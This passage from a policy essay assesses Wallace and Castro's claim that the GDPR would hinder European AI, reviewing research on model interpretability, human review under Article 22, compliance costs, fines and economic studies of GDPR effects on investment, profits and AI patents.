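One is Goodman and Flaxman's paper, which discusses the trade-off without testing it. Another, *On the Accuracy Versus Transparency Trade-Off of Data-Mining Models* (Kamwa, Samantaray and Joós, 2012), compared ways of predicting catastrophic failures in a power grid. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced neural networks and similar models with readable rules. *Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Interpretability for Predictive In Silico Modeling* (Johansson and colleagues, 2011) studied models for drug discovery and also found that opaque models tended to predict better. These two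 experiments show that the trade-off can occur, but not that it is inherent, and neither involved decisions about people.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the general claim. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that complex models often have little or no advantage when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age, income and previous convictions. A readable model also makes mistakes in the data easier to find, and fixing them can improve accuracy.

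There was evidence for this before 2018. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their readable model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 85.8 percent of the time, against 84.6 percent for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret. The researchers could also see that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Fewer asthmatic patients had died because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that followed the model might have sent them home.

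In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven generalised additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets. Generalised additive models are readable because they add up a separate effect for each variable, so anyone can plot how much income or age contributes. After 68,500 training runs, the researchers found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for data in tables.

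Some simple models are less accurate than complex ones. In *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, Lessmann and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight credit data sets, and several beat logistic regression, the industry's traditional choice. Even a small improvement is worth a lot to a bank with millions of customers. For images, speech and free text, no readable model is nearly as accurate as a large neural network. Wallace and Castro's premise is therefore much stronger for an AI that reads medical scans than for their own example of a loan.

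A company can also keep a complex model and explain its results afterwards. Tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each variable contributed to a prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. This does not reduce the model's accuracy, because the model stays the same, and it resembles what the Court of Justice later suggested.

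Explanations of complex models can be wrong. Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be as complex as the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race, but the explanation tools LIME and SHAP attributed their decisions to harmless variables. This matters legally because the court wants to know what the company "actually applied". The GDPR allows a lender to use a complex model, but the lender has to make sure that its explanations are true.

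### Are people any better?

Wallace and Castro argue that people are "far more like 'black boxes'" than algorithms are, and are often less accurate and more biased. A law that requires scrutiny only of algorithms might therefore encourage companies to use worse decision-makers.

Psychological research considerably supports Wallace and Castro's case. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found that statistical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average than expert judgment. People are also unreliable at explaining their own reasoning. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants did not notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

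The evidence on bias is more mixed, because algorithms often learn from human decisions. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined an American system that selected patients for extra care. The system used predicted medical costs as a measure of illness, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The bias was serious, but the researchers could measure it and propose a remedy, which is much harder to do for bias in the decisions of a thousand doctors.

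No individual patient could have discovered this by asking for an explanation. That favours Wallace and Castro's alternative to human review, disparate impact analysis, which compares a system's results across groups. But such an analysis would miss an error in one person's file, so a company needs some form of appeal as well as the statistical test.

Human review may not be a very good way to appeal an automated decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. People defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. This is a stronger argument against Article 22 than cost, though it applies less when the reviewer receives new information from the applicant.

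### Technology neutrality

Wallace and Castro propose holding people and machines to the same rules, based on how serious the decision is. The proposal is attractive because someone who loses a job has the same interest in knowing why, whether software or a manager made the decision.

American credit law already applies the same rule to human and automated decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. American lenders have still automated on a large scale. But the Act requires more than the "basic description" that Wallace and Castro proposed for algorithms, so treating people and machines alike could mean stricter duties for both.

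The best reply to Wallace and Castro is that automation changes how far a mistake spreads and how hard it is to contest. A biased loan officer harms the customers of one branch, while a faulty scoring system can harm applicants at every bank that uses it. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, the government used averaged annual income to calculate whether people had received too much in benefits. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, many of whom had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing. The calculation was simple enough for anyone to check, but the government had largely removed the officials who used to check it.

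A law that is neutral between human and automated decisions could treat the number of people affected as part of a decision's seriousness, but in practice it would then apply mostly to automated systems.

Neutrality can also be an argument against changes that help AI. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected to a special exemption for sensitive data in AI development because it would favour a single technology. Wallace and Castro have no obvious answer to this objection under their own principle.

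### Changes to the law

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to significant automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may make them. This alone might change little, since the Court of Justice already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions. The more important amendment would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then automate loan decisions without having to show that its staff couldn't handle them.

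The Council's first draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring of Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) draft of 21 May again describes the article as a right, but its recital keeps the point about contracts. It adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated systems should use the less intrusive one. Wallace and Castro had recommended abolishing human review, but neither the Commission nor the Council proposed this.

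The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce recommended removing Article 22, but ministers rejected the idea the following year after most respondents to a consultation opposed it. Parliament instead relaxed the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general prohibition now covers only significant decisions that use sensitive data. For other decisions, a company can rely on legitimate interests, without a contract or explicit consent. It must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A British bank can therefore automate lending more freely than a French one, but it must still pay someone to review refusals when customers complain.

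## Whether the GDPR has held back AI in Europe

Wallace and Castro predicted that the GDPR would leave European firms at a "competitive disadvantage" in AI, and that Europe would fall to "second-tier status" unless the law was amended. For them to be right, Europe must have less AI than it would have had without the GDPR, and the law must have set European firms back further than their foreign rivals. Evidence that Europe is behind the United States and China would not be enough to show this.

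Economists can only estimate what Europe would look like without the GDPR. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how European firms changed after the law took effect with how firms elsewhere changed over the same period. As an invented example, suppose AI patents grew at the same rate in Europe and elsewhere before the law, then grew by 50 percent in Europe and 70 percent elsewhere after it. An economist would attribute the gap to the law.

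Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, explains why the GDPR's effects are hard to measure well. The GDPR covers 31 countries and began in all of them at about the same time, so any other shock to the European economy after May 2018 can look like an effect of the law. Many American firms also have to obey it, which makes them an imperfect comparison.

### Compliance costs

Wallace and Castro quoted a privacy specialist who called the GDPR the "most complex piece of regulation the EU has ever produced". They expected companies to spend money on compliance that they could have spent on research. They complained of "over 250 pages of legalese", although the law takes up 88 pages in the EU's Official Journal.

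Wallace and Castro's main evidence is a 2016 survey by the consultancy Vanson Bourne for the security company Symantec. It found that 96 percent of organisations did not fully understand the GDPR, 74 percent did not believe they complied with it, and 23 percent did not expect to comply by the time it applied. Symantec, which sold products to companies worried about compliance, published these results 19 months before the GDPR applied, when companies still had time to prepare.

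Wallace and Castro also predicted a severe shortage of data protection officers, the people who monitor an organisation's compliance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) estimated that companies worldwide would need 75,000 officers, but it had only 30,000 members. Membership is a poor measure of how many people could do the job, especially since companies may give it to existing staff or outside consultants. Article 37 also requires officers only in public bodies and in organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data.

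Compliance was still expensive. According to Johnson, the IAPP estimated from survey answers that the Fortune 500 companies would spend $7.8 billion on it, or about $16 million each. In another survey, 74 percent of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000. But a retailer has to protect its customer records whether or not it uses AI, so most of this spending is not a cost of AI. The argument that the GDPR hampers AI is stronger for a start-up whose whole product depends on personal data.

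### Fines

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Wallace and Castro point out that this ceiling is proportionally higher for small companies, and that a €20 million fine could put a start-up out of business. They cite the security company NCC Group, which calculated that the £880,500 in fines the UK regulator issued in 2016 would have been £69 million under the GDPR, 78 times as much.

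Fines did rise steeply. In October 2020 the UK regulator fined British Airways £20 million and the hotel chain Marriott £18.4 million, together more than 40 times the 2016 total. But both companies had failed to protect customers' data from hackers, and Wallace and Castro themselves wanted large fines for negligent security.

Wallace and Castro also asked the EU to make fines proportional to harm and culpability. Article 83 of the GDPR already required most of this. Fines must be proportionate, and under the article's second paragraph regulators must consider the damage people suffered, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and what the company did to limit the damage.

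In December 2023, the Court of Justice strengthened the protection for companies by ruling that regulators may fine them only for intentional or negligent breaches. It did so in two cases decided on the same day, *Deutsche Wohnen*, about a German property company that had kept tenants' data for too long, and another about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app. A company is still at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know it was breaching the GDPR. So the rulings help a company that made a reasonable mistake, but not one that never looked into the rules.

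Wallace and Castro recommended no penalty for a company that tests an algorithm on personal data without hurting anyone. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, the absence of harm can reduce a fine but does not rule one out.

By September 2022, a public tracker listed 1,279 GDPR fines worth €2 billion in total, according to Johnson. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. Some cases have involved AI. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) mentions an Italian fine on Deliveroo over a system that rated its riders, a French fine on the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. These cases may frighten other developers, but the typical fine is far smaller than the one Wallace and Castro imagined for a start-up.

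### The Center's follow-ups

In May 2019, Chivot and Castro reduced the ten recommendations to five. They kept the proposals on reusing data, human review, explanations and fines, and left out those on erasure, portability and de-identified data. They still wanted to simplify the whole law eventually, but recommended "mending, not ending" it for now.

The fifth proposal revised the 2018 advice on public-interest exemptions. Chivot and Castro saw that separate national exemptions would divide the single market, so they wanted an independent advisory body to authorise public-interest uses across the EU. The body would also promote data innovation, which would make it an odd judge of when innovation should give way to privacy.

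Chivot and Castro also had a better answer to people who defend the GDPR as a matter of fundamental rights. They argued that governments have to choose between values, and that research that could cure a rare childhood illness is an ethical choice too. But they were less careful about evidence. They restated the 2018 forecast as fact after only a year, writing that the GDPR "has diminished" Europe's ability to develop and use AI.

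The following month, the Center published its evidence in Chivot's *What the Evidence Shows About the Impact of the GDPR*, which listed findings, many of them from surveys, under ten headings. In one survey, 74 percent of respondents told the German trade association Bitkom that data protection was the main obstacle to new technology, up from 45 percent in 2017. In another, 55 percent of 539 people who work on mergers said that worries about GDPR compliance had stopped a deal.

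The best evidence on the list came from the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman, who studied venture capital. They found that the number of monthly deals for EU technology firms fell by 26.1 percent between May 2018 and April 2019, relative to a control group of mainly American ventures. The fall was 30.7 percent for ventures that relied more on data and 15.5 percent for the others, as one would expect if the GDPR were the cause. Chivot presents these relative figures as simple decreases. If some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, the comparison would exaggerate how much investment Europe lost.

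The list has no data on AI, such as figures on AI companies, products, patents or use, so it could not show whether the central prediction of 2018 was coming true.

In December 2025, the Center's parent, ITIF, was still using venture capital data to make its case. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) cited a report by the economist Luis Garicano and others, and argued that large technology firms can afford to comply while small start-ups cannot. The percentage in the title matches the earlier estimate for the number of deals, which is different from the amount invested.

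### Evidence from outside AI

Independent research largely supports the claim that the GDPR hurt businesses. Johnson concluded that most studies found harm, particularly to small firms and those that depend on data. More apps left Google's Android store after May 2018, and fewer new ones entered. Websites used fewer outside advertising and analytics companies, though the number returned to its old level within months. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that the pharmaceutical companies most exposed to the GDPR ran about 18 percent fewer Phase II trials.

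These effects do not apply straightforwardly to AI. An advertising company that tracks people across websites has far more to lose from a privacy law than a company whose AI looks for faults in machine parts.

Studies of profits cover more of the economy. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) examined 276,638 firms in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020, and compared those in industries that sell a lot to European consumers with those in industries that sell little. Profits fell by 2.1 percent at the more exposed technology firms, while sales did not change. The effect faded after a year, which suggests that much of the cost was a one-off investment in compliance. This estimate supersedes the 8 percent fall in profits that a working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) reported across a wider sample.

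Frey and Presidente do not claim to prove that the GDPR caused the fall. They left EU companies out of the sample, so they cannot say whether European firms did worse than others, but their results suggest that the GDPR also hurt foreign firms. Johnson describes a more direct comparison by Koski and Valmari, who found that profit margins in Europe's data-intensive industries fell by 1.9 percent relative to American ones, but found no significant difference across all industries.

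### Studies of AI

*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) is the study closest to the 2018 argument. It sorts AI technologies by how much data they need and analyses patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents for data-saving AI and fewer for data-intensive AI, and firms based in the EU accounted for most of the change. The law also appears to have reduced the total number of AI patents in the EU.

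This is good evidence for Wallace and Castro's case, because it concerns AI itself and finds the effect mainly among European firms. Although learning from less data is not necessarily a step backwards, European firms may have moved away from data at a bad time, because the most capable AI systems since then have been large language models trained on huge amounts of data.

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, studied about 560,000 American AI patents from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019, and estimated that EU countries produced 10.8 percent fewer a year because of the GDPR. However, they date the effect from 2011, when they say the EU announced its plans. The Commission did not publish its proposal until January 2012, and the law applied only from 2018.

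Yoon and colleagues argue that inventors respond to an announcement without waiting for the law, and they report that the effect holds if they start in 2016 or 2018 instead. Yet their yearly results show a gap well before 2018. The eurozone debt crisis could explain it, as could the deep learning boom that began around 2012 and was strongest in North America. The researchers control for economic growth and research spending, but these controls probably don't capture the whole difference.

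In a student thesis at Lund University, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, Rydfors (2025) compared AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those in Canada and Israel. He found no statistically significant effect on the number of patents or the kind of AI they covered. With so few countries, he could easily have missed a moderate effect. Israel is also a doubtful comparison. Yoon and colleagues excluded it because they considered its privacy law as strict as the GDPR.

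Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and found that the EU had outperformed the United States in AI. They estimated that strict regulation explains only about 2 percent of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy. They also argue that innovation never fell in absolute terms after the GDPR, but it could still have grown less than it would have without the law. They appear to test the GDPR's effect mainly on patents for privacy technology, and to link AI patents to the later AI Act.

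The choice of patent office may explain some of the disagreement. Companies often file at home first, so Europe can look weaker in American records and stronger in European ones.

All four studies count patents, which are a poor measure of how much companies use AI. Wallace and Castro worried just as much about ordinary companies, such as a bank that scores loan applications, and these rarely patent anything. Johnson describes two studies that come closer to measuring use. Bessen and colleagues surveyed AI start-ups and found that the GDPR had led them to create new positions, reallocate resources and delete data. Start-ups with European customers used much the same data protection measures as those without, so the burden may not have fallen only on firms that serve Europe. Demirer and colleagues found that EU firms stored less data and did less computing on Microsoft's cloud after the GDPR.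 These firms may have cut back on AI, or they may have just deleted old customer records.

### Uneven enforcement

Arnal, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, blames the way authorities apply the GDPR more than the law itself. Her main example is Meta, which Britain and the EU treated differently under broadly the same law.

In May 2024 Meta told users that it would train its AI on their Facebook and Instagram posts from 2007 onwards. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and let people opt out. noyb complained to 11 national authorities, and in June Meta paused its plans at the Irish regulator's request. It also paused in Britain, but went ahead there in September after making it easier to object. The British regulator gave no formal approval and said it would keep watching.

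The Irish regulator instead asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion. Opinion 28/2024 took until December and left national authorities to judge each case. Arnal counts 46 authorities that could reach different views, including 16 in the German states. In May 2025, when the Cologne court refused to stop Meta's training, the company was about eight months behind its British timetable.

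This is convincing evidence that enforcement can cause delay, but it is only one case, involving an American company that was able to wait. The case also gives some support to Wallace and Castro's complaint about vague rules. They wanted lawmakers to amend the GDPR, while Arnal would give the Board a stronger role. Opinion at CEPS varied. CEPS's *We should revise the GDPR to unlock Europe's digital future* (2025), published a month before her article, called the law a "roadblock to digital progress" and proposed changing it.

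Others think regulators have been too soft. The European Policy Centre's *The EU has let US tech giants run riot* calls Ireland's record "dismal" and argues that firm enforcement against the largest American companies would make room for European start-ups. This might work if regulators concentrated on the largest companies. Stricter enforcement against all companies would probably raise costs, since several studies that Johnson reviews found larger effects where companies expected a strict regulator.

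### American and Chinese leadership

In late 2026 the most capable AI models come from American companies, and the best models anyone can download come from China. The pattern in patents is similar. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) found that between 2010 and 2023 China led in the number of AI patents and the United States led in citations from later patents, while Europe had a limited share.

This looks like the second-tier status Wallace and Castro predicted, but Europe was already behind when they wrote. They described the United States and China as the two powers competing to lead in AI, and noted that Europe had failed to produce a truly large internet company. Privacy laws also haven't kept other countries from leading in AI. China passed its own in 2021, and American developers have to follow the GDPR when they offer their models to Europeans.

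Money and computing power explain much of the American lead. Training a leading model takes huge data centres, which Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for with profits from businesses they built long before 2018. Tomić and Dragičević attribute most of the gap in research spending to structural causes such as shallower capital markets, public research funding and a different mix of industries. A European start-up also has to sell across 24 official languages and many national rules, a problem Corinna Schulze of SAP raised at the report's launch.

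These explanations partly involve the GDPR. If Jia, Jin and Wagman are right, the law made capital scarcer for the ventures that use the most data. But it cannot explain a shortage of data centres, and repealing it would not get more built. The privacy law blog TeachPrivacy calls it "magical thinking" to expect that cutting back the GDPR and the AI Act will produce European AI.

### What cost studies leave out

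Even if the GDPR were proven to have held back AI, that would not show the law was a mistake, because people may value the privacy they gained. Johnson describes a study in which Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish students, before the law applied, how much they would pay for four of its rights. The answers came to €6.50 a month, or €78 a year. Students are not typical of Europeans, and people often say they would pay more than they would.

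Europeans do not seem to feel much better protected. Annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 found no increase in their sense of control over their data. Chivot cites a 2019 European Commission survey in which 81 percent of those who share personal information online felt they had only partial or no control over it.

How people feel is an incomplete measure, though, because they rarely know what data companies hold about them. When European firms store less data, developers have less to train AI on, but less can be stolen. The economic studies mostly measure the first effect. Frey and Presidente acknowledge this and take no position on whether the GDPR did more good than harm.
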